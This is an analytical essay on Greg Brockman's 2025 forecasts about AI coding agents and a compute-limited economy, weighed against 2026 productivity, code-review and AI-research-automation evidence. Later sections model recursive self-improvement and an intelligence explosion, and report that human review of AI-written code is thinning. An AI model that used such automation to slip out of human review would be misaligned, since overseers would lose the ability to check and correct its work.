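# Greg Brockman's 2025 vision of AI software engineers and an economy limited by computing power

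## What Brockman said in 2025, and how firmly

Greg Brockman is the president of OpenAI and has also run its ChatGPT product business since July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Greg Brockman Takes Over OpenAI Product Business After Fidji Simo’s Departure* (2026). He left college in 2010 to join the payments company Stripe, became its chief technology officer, and left in 2015 to co-found OpenAI, according to Thompson's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (2026).

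On three public occasions between May and August 2025, Brockman described where he thought AI was taking software and the economy. He expected AI systems to do software engineering as coworkers and compute to become the resource that people wanted more of. Compute means the computing power that trains and runs AI models and, by extension, the chips, data centers and energy behind it. "Compute-bound economy" is a handy label for an economy limited more by the supply of compute than by labor or materials, but Brockman's own phrases were "AI powered economy" and compute in "very hot demand". He was mostly speaking off the cuff, so interpreting his views depends heavily on the exact words and on who was speaking.

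### The Codex launch, 16 May

The first occasion was a livestream in which OpenAI introduced Codex, its coding agent. An agent is an AI model that works on a task over many steps by using tools, such as by running commands and editing files. (OpenAI had used the name Codex in 2021 for an unrelated model that powered the autocomplete tool GitHub Copilot.) A notice on the company's forum, *OpenAI Livestream today* (2025), lists the presenters as Brockman, Jerry Tworek, Joshua Ma, Hanson Wang, Thibault Sottiaux, Katy Shi and Andrey Mishchenko.

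The product ran on codex-1, which *Introducing Codex* (OpenAI, 2025) describes as a version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, adapted to software work by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks. In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks many times, and training adjusts it towards the attempts that scored well. One presenter said on the livestream that OpenAI scored whole jobs, from writing the code to running the tests, and also checked the code's style.

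A user typed a task into ChatGPT and pressed a button. Codex then opened a sandbox, an isolated environment on OpenAI's servers, containing a copy of the user's repository (the store of a project's code). There it could read and change files and run the project's tests. Most tasks took between 1 and 30 minutes. Each task had its own sandbox, so a user could start several at once and do something else while they ran. When a task finished, the user could ask for revisions or open a pull request, which submits a proposed code change for review before it is merged. At launch Codex had no internet access while it worked, but OpenAI added optional access on 3 June.

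Programmers could steer the agent with AGENTS.md, a text file in the repository that describes how the code is organized, which tests to run and what conventions to follow. In the demonstration, the file also included an instruction to print a picture made of text characters, and the agent printed a cat. The agent then worked on a real bug report about a command that failed on file names with special characters. It wrote a small script to reproduce the fault, fixed the code, added a test for it and ran the style checks. The presenter guessed that the same change would have taken at least half an hour by hand, perhaps hours.

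This way of working is delegation, which means handing an agent a whole task and checking the result later instead of working with it line by line. Checking is the hard part, and Codex helped by supplying a summary with links to the command logs and test results. These were useful in the livestream, where one finished task looked fine at first glance but its log showed that the tests had not passed, apparently because a software package was missing from the sandbox. OpenAI called it "essential" that users review and validate all of the agent's code themselves before using it. It also listed things Codex could not yet do, such as take a correction in the middle of a task, and one of the presenters said of delegating work to it that "this by no means works all the time".

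Brockman opened and closed the livestream. Coconote's *Future of Software Engineering with Codex*, an automatic transcript of the event, has no speaker labels, but McKay's *Meet Codex*, a news report from the same day, credits him by name with lines from both ends. In the opening he made his best-known forecast, that software engineering was changing and "by the end of 2025 it's going to look fundamentally different". In the closing he said that Codex in the cloud and OpenAI's other coding tool, which runs on the programmer's own laptop, would merge into one assistant, a "remote co-worker with its own computer" that could also look over the programmer's shoulder. A programmer leaving for lunch would ask it to finish the change, and the work would move to the cloud.

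Tworek, who had just introduced himself, made the remark that "you can spin up one agent, 10 agents, or 10,000 agents", which is easy to misattribute to Brockman. Tworek was describing how far OpenAI's infrastructure could scale on launch day, not making a forecast. McKay ends by quoting Brockman as saying that Codex "feels like a co-worker with its own computer" and does its work while the user keeps coding or grabs lunch, but those sentences are not in the transcript. The quotation also changes Brockman's meaning, because it presents what he said the two tools should become as a description of the product as it stood.

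### The AI Engineer World's Fair, 4 June

Less than three weeks later, the podcast host known as swyx interviewed Brockman on stage in San Francisco, at a conference for engineers who build with AI. The organizer, AI Engineer (2025), put attendance at about 3,000. The schedule on Sessionize (2025) lists a 40-minute session in the keynote room at 4:45 p.m. on Wednesday 4 June. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, sent in two questions on video. The transcript from AI Engineer (2025) again lacks speaker names, but with two people on stage it is usually clear who is talking.

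Much of the conversation was about Brockman's career. It turned to the future when swyx asked what he thought of vibe coding, which means building software by telling a model in plain language what you want and trying out what it produces. Brockman liked it, and went on to describe OpenAI's "vision" for agents that really work. A user could run 100, 1,000 or 100,000 of them, would treat them more like coworkers, and would expect them to keep working in the cloud while the user slept with the laptop closed. He called it "my prediction" that interactive coding would keep growing, but that agents working on their own would "really intercept and overtake" it. He expected the larger change to come in old software, such as programs in the decades-old language COBOL that companies find painful to move to anything newer. When asked for productivity figures, he offered only early adoption numbers.

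Huang's second question was how the work of engineers would change as OpenAI's models approached AGI (artificial general intelligence), a loose term for AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Brockman was noticeably less definite than he had been at the launch. "It's all on the table", he said. AI might write all the code, there might be a single AI "in the sky", or there might be many specialized agents that each needed a lot of human work to set up. He thought the evidence was moving towards many different models. He said the economy was heading towards being "fundamentally powered by AI", and although it was not there yet, he could see it on the horizon. He added that the point was "how do we get 10X more activity, 10X more economic output", rather than which share of today's tasks AI would take over.

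### The Latent Space podcast, 15 August

The third appearance was an interview of a little over an hour on a podcast for AI engineers. A podcast directory dates the episode, Latent Space's *Greg Brockman on OpenAI's Road to AGI* (2025), to 15 August. Swyx hosted it with Alessio, the founder of Kernel Labs. They recorded it the week after OpenAI released GPT-5, then its newest main model. The transcript in Latent Space's *How GPT5 + Codex took over Agentic Coding* has speaker labels, which makes it the safest of the three to quote.

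Brockman described the coworker in more detail here. He wanted one agent that people could either message and leave to work alone or have beside them at the keyboard, as they would a good colleague. He also wanted it to remember what it had learned, unlike a junior programmer who arrives every morning having forgotten everything. He advised programmers to become "a manager of not an agent, but of agents", and in the meantime to divide their code into self-contained pieces that a model could work on alone. He also expected a growing share of compute to go to inference (running a trained model to produce answers or actions) rather than to training.

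The remark about compute after AGI came in the last few minutes, after swyx had announced lightning questions. Swyx asked for a short note to the year 2045. Brockman replied that 2045 was very hard to imagine at the current pace, and that he hoped for "amazing abundance". Swyx then asked whether a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, would even be necessary then. Brockman said it was unclear whether money would still mean anything once a machine could make any material good almost for free, but that compute was "very clearly going to be in very hot demand". He thought people who did no work would still have their material needs met, and that the open question was how society would share out the compute.

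### Which of the claims events could test

Brockman chose the date himself for only one of these forecasts. "By the end of 2025" was seven and a half months away, and he did not qualify it with "I think." But he gave no measure or threshold for "fundamentally different," which could refer to the share of new code that agents write, how engineers spend their day, or how many engineers a company hires. Someone could therefore call the forecast right based on the most enthusiastic teams in December 2025, or wrong based on employment across the industry.

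On a fourth occasion, an OpenAI podcast from September 2025 quoted by Latent Space, Brockman recalled that the company had started the year with the goal of "an agentic software engineer by the end of the year". This is more concrete than the launch-day line, but it is a goal rather than a prediction, and Brockman added that working out "exactly what that means" had been part of the job. In August he came close to giving a second date when he advised programmers not to build too much around the weaknesses of current models, because he expected those to shrink greatly within six months. He did not specify which weaknesses he meant or how much they would shrink.

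Brockman's claims about agents give a direction but no date. The figure of 100,000 agents is the last in a series of round numbers. It depends on having agents "that really work", and it describes how many a person could run, not how many anyone would. Codex could work with the user's laptop closed from the start, because it ran on OpenAI's machines, but tasks long enough to fill a night were still to come. The 

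prediction that delegation will overtake interactive coding is easier to test, because it compares two quantities that someone could in principle count. OpenAI made the same prediction in writing at the launch, when it said it believed that handing tasks to several agents at once would become "the de facto way engineers produce high-quality code". Without a deadline, though, events can confirm the prediction but never quite refute it. Brockman and OpenAI also expected the two ways of working to merge. If an agent works with a programmer all morning and finishes the job alone over lunch, it is unclear whether to count the work as interactive or delegated.

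Tenfold economic output is an aspiration. Brockman asked how to reach it and gave no start or end year, so it would be unfair to score it as a forecast.

Brockman's remark about compute is unusual because "very clearly" is about as confident as he gets in any of the three conversations, yet he was describing a world after AGI that he had just called hard to imagine. Nobody can check that prediction yet. He also made a smaller claim about the present, that the researchers with the most compute inside OpenAI could already take on the biggest projects, which is a factual question. How far one claim supports the other depends on his reasoning about scarcity, which needs to be examined separately.

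Brockman also had a commercial interest in this vision. OpenAI sells coding agents and buys enormous amounts of compute, so a future full of agents and short of compute would justify both its product and its spending. He could still be right, and he was in a better position than most to see what the next models could do. But his interest is a reason to give less weight to a sweeping statement at a product launch than to the more careful answer he gave Huang.

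Brockman attached no probabilities to any of these claims, and he did not set out a scenario in which one development leads to the next by a certain time. He also did not explicitly predict, in any of the three appearances, the automation of AI research, meaning AI systems that design, run and interpret the experiments that improve AI. He talked about what was holding research back, and he described GPT-5 as a partner for mathematicians and physicists. He came closest to such a prediction when replying to Alessio, who had asked GPT-5 to build tools that would make it a better programmer and found that it hardly used them. Brockman attributed this largely to training, and said that a model able to build up its own library of tools would probably be needed to solve the hardest open problems. He did not say when he expected such a model, or whether those problems included AI research.

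## AI agents as software engineers

The phrase "AI software engineer" covers both tools that complete a line of code and systems that might one day maintain a product for years. Brockman's claims are easier to test if we distinguish four degrees of autonomy.

### From finishing a line to owning a system

The lowest degree is code completion, in which a model suggests the next few lines while a programmer types. GitHub Copilot made this common after its launch in June 2022. In interactive pairing, the programmer describes a change, then watches and corrects an agent as it edits the files and runs the tests. In delegation, which Codex was built for, the programmer hands over a bounded task, such as fixing a bug. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, call the tools for these three ways of working autocomplete, "sync" agents and "async" agents. They add that the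 distinction between sync and async has become less clear, because Codex and its rival Claude Code can work either way.

The fourth degree is responsibility for a system over time. An engineer who owns a payment system decides what to change and what to leave alone, remembers why an odd piece of code is there, and takes the call when the system fails at night. Unlike a bounded task, this responsibility has no endpoint at which someone can check the work, and much of it is work that nobody assigned.

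The AI coworker Brockman envisioned combines pairing with delegation and has some of what the fourth degree would need. He wanted it to have a lasting memory and auditable access to a company's infrastructure, but he kept a human in charge as the manager of several agents. He even saw an advantage over human staff, telling Latent Space that models do not mind being micromanaged, whereas a person who had to report on every command would probably quit. His own use of models in August 2025 was more cautious than this vision. He gave them side tasks where a mistake would do little harm and worked on the hardest problem himself.

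In early April 2026, Brockman said that users are responsible for their agents' work. In *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Kantrowitz asked him about his image of a user as the CEO of a fleet of hundreds of thousands of agents. Brockman replied that if an agent breaks your website, "it's not really the agent's fault. It's your fault." OpenAI's goal of an "agentic software engineer" by the end of 2025 therefore makes most sense as a goal about delegation. An agent that reliably turned a bug report into good code would have met it, even with the user still responsible for the result.

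How well delegation works also depends on the code. Brockman advised building software from small modules, each with a clear purpose, good documentation and fast tests. People would decide how the modules fit together, which he thought was fairly easy, and the model would fill in the details. The tests should be fast because a model might run them 100 or 1,000 times as often as a person would, by his rough guess in the AI Engineer interview. Much of this is ordinary good practice, which programmers skip because they can keep the missing context in their heads. Brockman summarized his advice as writing code that a junior developer could work on.

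### How much code AI writes

AI assistance with coding was already common before Codex. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* summarizes a study in *Science* of about 160,000 GitHub developers, which estimated that AI supported around a third of new software functions in the United States by the end of 2024. Delegating whole tasks to AI was much rarer. In June 2025 Brockman said that Codex had written a low double-digit percentage of OpenAI's pull requests without help. He also said that about 24,000 Codex pull requests had been merged in public GitHub repositories in roughly the previous day. He gave both numbers from memory, and neither measures productivity.

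His best-known figure since then is that coding agents went from "writing 20% of your code to writing 80% of your code" over the course of December. He said this when asked what startups should do, according to the transcript in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's Greg Brockman* (2026). He was speaking at an event for founders and researchers, which Sequoia Capital's *AI Ascent 2026* (2026) dates to April 20. "Your" means developers in general, or at least the ones in the room. The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company's code* (2026), citing Business Insider, misreported the figure as a statistic about OpenAI. Speaking about OpenAI's own code on The Knowledge Project's *Greg Brockman*, he said "it's hard to know what percent is not" written by AI. He had also told Kantrowitz that the models went from 20% to 80% of "your tasks", which is a different quantity. The numbers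 are best taken as an insider's impression of a sudden change.

Codex had only about 600,000 weekly users at the start of 2026, according to 虎嗅网's *被骂了一年的Codex，怎么突然爆了？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site. By June it had more than 5 million, and OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) says about 20% of users were "knowledge workers" outside software development. Later figures are not directly comparable, because in July OpenAI began to announce one total for Codex and ChatGPT Work, a sister product for research and office tasks. 字母榜's *每天增长100万用户，Codex总算扬眉吐气了* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not define an "active" user. The combined total had passed 40 million a week by October, according to 机器之心's *Tibo的Codex翻盘记* (2026), but nobody outside OpenAI can tell how many of those people were writing software.

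Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, said in May 2026 that its model wrote over 80% of the company's own code, according to 虎嗅网's *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026). Yet The Next Web reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already claimed 90% in 2025. The share may have fallen, but more likely the two figures measure different things.

The figure from public code is lower. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 2,135 GitHub repositories belonging to 224 organizations that develop AI or run notable AI projects, and found traces of AI-written code in 17% of pull requests by the end of the study period. This is a minimum, because programmers can paste in a model's work without leaving a trace. Still, it is far below 80%, even though these organizations should be among the most eager users of AI.

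### Twice the pull requests, a third more releases

None of these shares measures how much more software people get. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest look inside a company, a mid-sized business software firm. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told the engineers to double their merged pull requests within twelve months by using AI. The study uses records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, and logs of who used which AI tool and when.

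The firm reached that point in the tenth month. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times. Some of that rise might have happened without AI, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, and with that of colleagues in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. Two other methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, gave average gains of 14 to 18%, and neither result was statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers think those methods understate a benefit that grows with practice. They also regard the firm as an unusually favorable case because it paid for unlimited use of the tools.

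By April 2026 the firm labeled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored, but its output had only about doubled. Output would have grown tenfold if people had kept writing as much as before. Instead, pull requests without the AI label fell from around 21 a month per developer to four or five, so AI mostly replaced typing that people used to do.

Code quality did not visibly collapse. The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change stayed flat, although the number of reverts per developer rose about 1.4 times. Reverts are a crude measure of quality, however, because they miss outages, security holes and code that will be hard to maintain years later. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, which is evidence against the suspicion that engineers hit the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

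Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022. In older ones, the gain was only 12%, too small to distinguish from chance. This difference fits Brockman's advice about code structure, although the newer repositories also used more modern technology. It also conflicts with his expectation that the larger change would come in old software.

The strain appeared in code review, where the firm's pull requests increased 3.1-fold while its pool of reviewers increased 1.5-fold, about doubling the load on each reviewer. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

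OpenAI had met the same problem earlier. On its podcast in September 2025, quoted by Latent Space, it called review "the big bottleneck" and said it had built a Codex reviewer that staff missed when it broke. By February 2026 OpenAI had cut review from 10–15 minutes to 2–3, according to the Lenny's Podcast episode *Engineers are becoming sorcerers* (2026). The time saved does not show whether reviews improved because the machine had already caught the mistakes, or just became less careful.

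The GitHub data in *Comprehension Audits* are mixed on whether AI-assisted code gets less human review. Humans other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without traces of AI, the same as in early 2024. The median gap between these and AI-assisted pull requests was 8.1 percentage points, but it disappeared when the researchers weighted the data by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people caused it. Review was rarest for a group the paper calls "fleet operators". Humans reviewed fewer than 30% of their pull requests, down from about 50% in early 2024.

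Demirer and colleagues followed the gains further, from written code to released software. They combined GitHub records with Microsoft's usage data for more than 100,000 developers, and matched each adopter of a tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. Autocomplete raised the number of commits (saved bundles of related changes) by about 40%. Adding sync agents brought the total gain to 140%, and async agents to 180%. The further the work got towards users, the less of this remained:

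| What the researchers counted | Level with all three kinds of tool (1 = no AI) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Their explanation is that each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort, and that neither is a good replacement for the other. They estimate the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another, at 0.25. In their model, this limits the benefit of automating an earlier stage. If a 1% increase in the material coming into a stage raises its output by θ%, then unlimited material with fixed human effort would multiply its output by at most (1 − θ)^(−1/3). With θ at 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration, unlimited code would raise the next stage's output by 26%. The calculation leaves out that people can move from writing code to reviewing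 it, so the real limit should be higher.

Suppose a release takes 100 hours, of which 40 go on coding and 60 on deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and shipping. If coding became 10 times faster, it would take 4 hours and the release would take 64, making the whole process only 1.56 times as fast. If the extra code also added 10 hours of review, the release would take 74 hours and the speedup would fall to 1.35 times. Even if coding were instant, the release would still take 60 hours, a speedup of 1.67 times.

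Both research teams cite an older, even less favorable result. In a 2025 randomized trial by the AI evaluation group METR, experienced open-source developers worked 19% slower with AI. The trial tested the tools of early 2025, so it is now more useful as history than as a guide to the agents of late 2026.

### Would tenfold easier work mean more engineers?

In August 2025 Brockman said OpenAI wanted more people because it had too little software and was far behind on cleaning up old code. He did not think better tools would shrink its engineering staff. If tools made such work 10x easier, he said, "we're going to be able to do 100x more things".

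The hiring claim depends on the amount of software growing by a larger factor (100) than the ease of making it (10). If "10x easier" means a tenth of the labor per unit of software, then 100 times the software needs 100 × 1/10 = 10 times the labor. If the price of software falls in line with the labor it takes, a tenfold price cut raises the quantity a hundredfold, which implies an elasticity of demand of 2 (log 100 divided by log 10). Under the same assumption, total labor changes by a factor of 10^(ε − 1), where ε is the elasticity. At an elasticity of 1, employment stays the same. At 0.5, people want about 3.2 times as much software, and making it takes about a third of the original labor.

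There is a reasonable case that demand for software is highly elastic. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Codex Team*, an interview with two members of that team, argues that large teams build most of today's apps for millions of users, and that cheap development would create demand for software made for one person or a small group. Brockman was also describing a real backlog, but OpenAI is a fast-growing company with a great deal of money, so its demand for engineers is weak evidence about demand at a bank or a hospital.

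The assumption of a tenfold productivity gain looks weaker than the assumption about demand. In the invented example, the labor per release falls to 0.64 of its earlier level, not to a tenth. With an elasticity of 2, the number of releases would rise to 2.4 times its earlier level and total labor to 1.56 times, so hiring would still increase, but by far less than tenfold. With an elasticity of 0.5, total labor would fall by a fifth. The tools also cost money, so prices may not fall as far as the labor per release does. At the firm He and colleagues studied, spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026.

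The limited evidence on demand does not favor an elasticity as high as 2, at least for consumer apps. Demirer and colleagues looked at four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, and found more new apps since mid-2025 but no increase in the total use of new apps in their first three months. Their data exclude software that companies build for themselves, which is the kind in Brockman's backlog.

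The evidence on jobs is mixed. The growth figures from He and colleagues' firm imply that about 50% more people were opening pull requests in April 2026 than in early 2025. Some of the additional people may have been new hires, and others were probably managers who had rarely written code before, a group whose output rose especially fast. The Next Web reported in 2026 that technology companies had laid off thousands of engineers over two years and that managers increasingly gave AI as the reason. But layoff counts omit hiring, and blaming AI is more flattering than saying the company had hired too many people. The 2026 evidence therefore does not show whether AI had raised or lowered the total number of software jobs, let alone confirm a tenfold rise.

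### Was software engineering "fundamentally different" by the end of 2025?

AI agents more or less changed how OpenAI's engineers worked in 2025, though the leap Brockman describes came only in December. In August he still saw no real change in how the company structured its teams. In September Thibault Sottiaux, one of the presenters at the Codex launch, said that a new model had worked for up to seven hours on complex restructuring of code. For years Brockman had tested models by asking for a website that had once taken him months to build. During 2025 this took about four hours and many prompts, and in December a single prompt was enough. By February 2026 about 95% of the engineers on OpenAI's API platform, the service that sells its models to developers, used Codex, often with 10 to 20 agents running in parallel. That is a different way of working by ordinary standards, though far short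 of 100,000 agents. All of this evidence comes from people at OpenAI.

The forecast was a few months too early for early adopters elsewhere. The firm with the doubling target had hardly any AI-labeled pull requests before June 2025, and their share rose fastest after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The firm's engineers were still in the middle of the change at the end of December, and output per developer approached double only in April 2026.

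For the profession as a whole, Brockman was wrong about the date. Most programmers had tried AI by then, and a Google report cited by He et al. put adoption at 90% in 2025. But that figure "adoption" counts programmers who only accept a few suggested lines, while Brockman's forecast was about delegating work to agents. Codex had 600,000 weekly users in early 2026, less than a quarter of Claude Code's total, so Codex alone understates the use of agents. Even so, its eightfold growth over the next five months suggests that most of the switch to delegation was still to come.

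By late 2026 the claim was much easier to defend. *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents* (Constantin, 2026) reported company data showing that agents had spread to almost everyone at OpenAI, including people who do not program. Agents were also taking on larger tasks. At the Sequoia event Brockman described a systems engineer who had got little value from several earlier models. The engineer gave a newer one the design for a complicated optimization and went to bed, planning to hand the job to the team for the following week. By morning the model had written the code, found that it was slow, measured where the time went and fixed it. This is one anecdote from someone selling the product, but it matches Brockman's 2025 picture of an agent that works while its user sleeps, although the engineer still chose the problem and wrote the design.

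## Automating AI research

Automating AI research would mean leaving even the choice of problem and the design to AI. Like software engineering, AI research can be automated to different degrees.

### From research code to a closed loop

Writing research code is the part of AI research closest to ordinary programming, but it is harder to delegate. Brockman explained in the AI Engineer interview that a mistake in a training system may only make the finished model slightly worse, so researchers want to understand every component that could affect the result. Passing tests is therefore weaker evidence that the code is correct than it is for other software, such as a payment system, where a mistake usually causes an error that someone notices.

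Running experiments means starting training runs, keeping them going and interpreting the results. Brockman pointed out that hardware failures, which hardly matter when each of the model's attempts lasts 30 seconds, become a serious problem when an attempt lasts for days and relies on outside tools that can't be restored to an earlier state.

Choosing which experiments to run takes judgment. Brockman told Latent Space that after OpenAI trained GPT-4, its researchers had about ten ideas for making the model reason reliably. Most of them failed, and making one work took many people several years. An automated researcher would have to come up with such a list and know when to persist with an idea that was not working yet.

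In a closed loop, AI does all of this with little human input, and each improved model produces its successor. This is usually called recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* illustrates a similar progression with an employee's career. The employee starts by fixing a broken button that someone else reported, then investigates why a network slows down, and eventually decides what the team should build next quarter. In June 2026 Anthropic said it had not yet reached recursive self-improvement.

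### What Brockman said about AI doing research

Brockman's 2025 remarks concern the earlier stages more than the loop. In August he said models should get very good "very soon" at writing CUDA kernels, the low-level programs that tell Nvidia's chips how to carry out a calculation. Kernels demand expertise and abstract thinking, but each is a self-contained problem. Faster kernels allow more training on the same chips, so a model that writes them well is already helping to improve AI, though this conclusion is an inference, since Brockman was talking about engineering. In 2026 he brought up kernels again when Thompson asked about the temptation to leave work for future AI. He said it always takes "a little bit longer than you expect", but the results are then surprisingly powerful.

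He also told Thompson that OpenAI had used its own model to help design its chip, Jalapeño. About a month before a deadline, the team had optimizations that it knew were correct but did not understand. It spent the month getting more of them instead of studying the ones it had. When the engineers later read the work, they found many optimizations from their own list that they would never have got to. In this case AI mostly made up for a shortage of labor, and it could work unsupervised because the team had designed the whole process around automatic verification.

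Brockman's best evidence in 2025 on AI's ability to choose experiments came from outside AI research. Laboratory scientists asked OpenAI's o3 model for hypotheses and tested the five it gave them. Four failed and one worked. The feedback was that the successful result could appear in a mid-tier journal and was comparable to the work of a third- or fourth-year PhD student. Applying this to AI research is again an inference. A success rate of one in five is excellent if each test takes an afternoon, but much less attractive if each requires a large training run.

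Brockman thought two parts of an engineer's job remained hard for models. One was architecture, or how to put a system together, though he saw models "starting to get kind of good" at it. The other was making decisions that depend on talking to people, because models lacked the context. He thought the hardest open problems would probably require tool-building, which was also still at an early stage. These remarks suggest, though he did not say so, that AI would take over writing research code well before it took over research judgment.

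### Algorithms or compute?

In June 2025 swyx listed five possible bottlenecks for GPT-6, including compute and algorithms, and asked which limited OpenAI most. Brockman declined to rank them, but said that "basic research is back". He said OpenAI had pushed compute and data so far that algorithms were again "almost a long pole", the item holding up everything else. In August Alessio asked whether reinforcement learning was limited by the people who write the training tasks or by how efficiently models learn from them. Brockman replied instead that "the bottleneck is always computing".

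Brockman reasoned that reinforcement learning needs very little human material. In early training on text, a model may need hundreds of thousands of examples of a behavior to learn it. In reinforcement learning, a person might write one task, or ten, or a hundred, and the model tries each one perhaps 10,000 times. A hundred tasks would then produce a million attempts. Each hour of human work supports much more training than before, but the compute required grows with the number of attempts.

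The two statements are compatible if research produces algorithms and uses up compute. A laboratory held back by its algorithms can want more compute to test new ones. Brockman's own stories include examples of both limits. When OpenAI was training a system to play the video game Dota 2, its researchers expected an existing algorithm to stop improving and planned to invent a better one. Instead, it kept improving as they repeatedly doubled the number of processor cores, which showed that they had been short of compute. Getting language models to reason, on the other hand, took those ten ideas and years of deliberate work.

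"Always" is still too strong. If compute were the only thing that ever limited progress, hiring another researcher would achieve nothing, yet AI companies were offering researchers and engineers enormous signing bonuses that summer. Brockman's June answer, that a laboratory should keep all the inputs in balance, is the more plausible one. (By 2026 he had added another constraint, telling Thompson that safety, security and alignment were becoming "almost the bottleneck to development", although he also called OpenAI "so compute bottlenecked".)

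### What ten times the research labor would buy

How far automation could speed up research depends on whether labor can stand in for compute. A standard production function shows how much is at stake:

Y = (0.5K^r + 0.5L^r)^(1/r)

Here Y is research output, K is compute for experiments, L is research labor, and r sets how easily compute and labor can replace each other. Suppose AI raises L from 1 to 10 while K stays at 1. If the inputs are perfect substitutes (r = 1), output rises to 0.5 + 5 = 5.5 times its starting level. If they are complements, so that each is of little use without the other (r = −1), output rises only to 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.82 times its starting level, and no amount of extra labor could raise it above 2 times.

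The value of extra compute also changes. With ten units of labor, doubling compute (K) would raise output by 9% if r = 1, but by 83% if r = −1. If the inputs are complements, automating research would therefore make Brockman's August statement truer than when he made it.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to find out which case fits real laboratories. They used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period, and the more companies increased their compute per employee in response, the more easily compute and researchers must be able to replace each other. Whitfill and Wu measured this with the elasticity of substitution, which equals 1/(1 − r). The inputs are substitutes if it is above 1 and complements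 if it is below 1.

Their baseline estimate of the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor is 2.58, which makes the two good substitutes. They then replaced compute with the number of experiments a laboratory can run at close to the size of its largest models. Such experiments required more compute as models grew, and the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

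Both estimates are unreliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they took a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. This means they assumed the number of large experiments rather than measuring it, and they warn that the second estimate could be "badly wrong" as a result. The baseline estimate uses better data, but accounting for the size of training runs completely changed the result, which should not have happened if the baseline were correctly specified.

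Whether compute and labor are substitutes or complements matters most for the closed loop, in which AI does the research that improves AI. Whitfill and Wu ask whether automated researchers could set off explosive improvement in algorithms with no new chips. If compute and labor are substitutes, they could, provided that research effort grows faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas. If they are complements, an explosion would require improvements to become so much easier to find that human researchers could have started it by themselves, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible. Researchers already try ideas on small models and extrapolate the results to large ones. If AI became much better than people at this extrapolation, a laboratory could get around the limit by learning more from the same compute.

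Even with enough compute, tasks that only people can do may hold up research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites Whitfill and Wu's concern about experiments but models this bottleneck instead, treating research as many interdependent tasks. Making AI cheaper to run gives a laboratory more AI labor for the tasks AI can already do, whereas making it more capable reduces the share of tasks that still need a person. That share would include the decisions that Brockman said depended on talking to people.

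Another disagreement concerns the same quantity without estimating it from company accounts. Anthropic thought that doubling its overall progress by making staff more productive would take a gain roughly ten times larger than the one it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts that at about 40 times, and its author guesses that speeding up labor about 5 times would be enough. Fitting the production function to these views gives a rough comparison, although making people work faster is not quite the same as adding more of them:

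| Assumption | Elasticity of substitution | Output with 10 times the labor | Limit with unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes | infinite | 5.5 | none |
| Baseline estimate from company data | 2.58 | 4.6 | none |
| 5 times the labor doubles progress | 0.74 | 2.5 | about 7 |
| 40 times the labor doubles progress | 0.51 | 1.8 | about 2.1 |
| Estimate based on large experiments | 0 | 1 | 1 |

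### How far automation had got by late 2026

Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate appears in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which also proposes tracking how well people oversee AI agents and how companies divide up their compute. Anthropic used Claude models to rate how much of the work AI had led. Overly generous ratings could make the 26% too high, but they are less likely to explain the whole rise unless the models doing the rating or the mix of work also changed. Humans still supervised the work that Claude led.

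The gain in speed depends on how much staff time that 26% used to take and how much it takes now. If it had once taken 26% of the staff's time and now took none, the same people could do about 1.35 times as much. Any larger gain would have to come from AI helping with the other 74%.

AI seems to have sped up AI research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on an 11-week investigation in which evaluators saw internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup. According to Globaia, the gain came mainly from AI assisting researchers. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though staff described "signs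 of life".

The estimate is uncertain. The speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Taken at face value, though, the central figures mean that AI alone had raised the pace to about 1.8 times. With compute fixed, reaching that pace in the production function would take nine times the labor if r = −1, but slightly less than four times if the elasticity is 0.74. The second figure looks more believable, which is weak evidence against the strictest version of the compute bottleneck.

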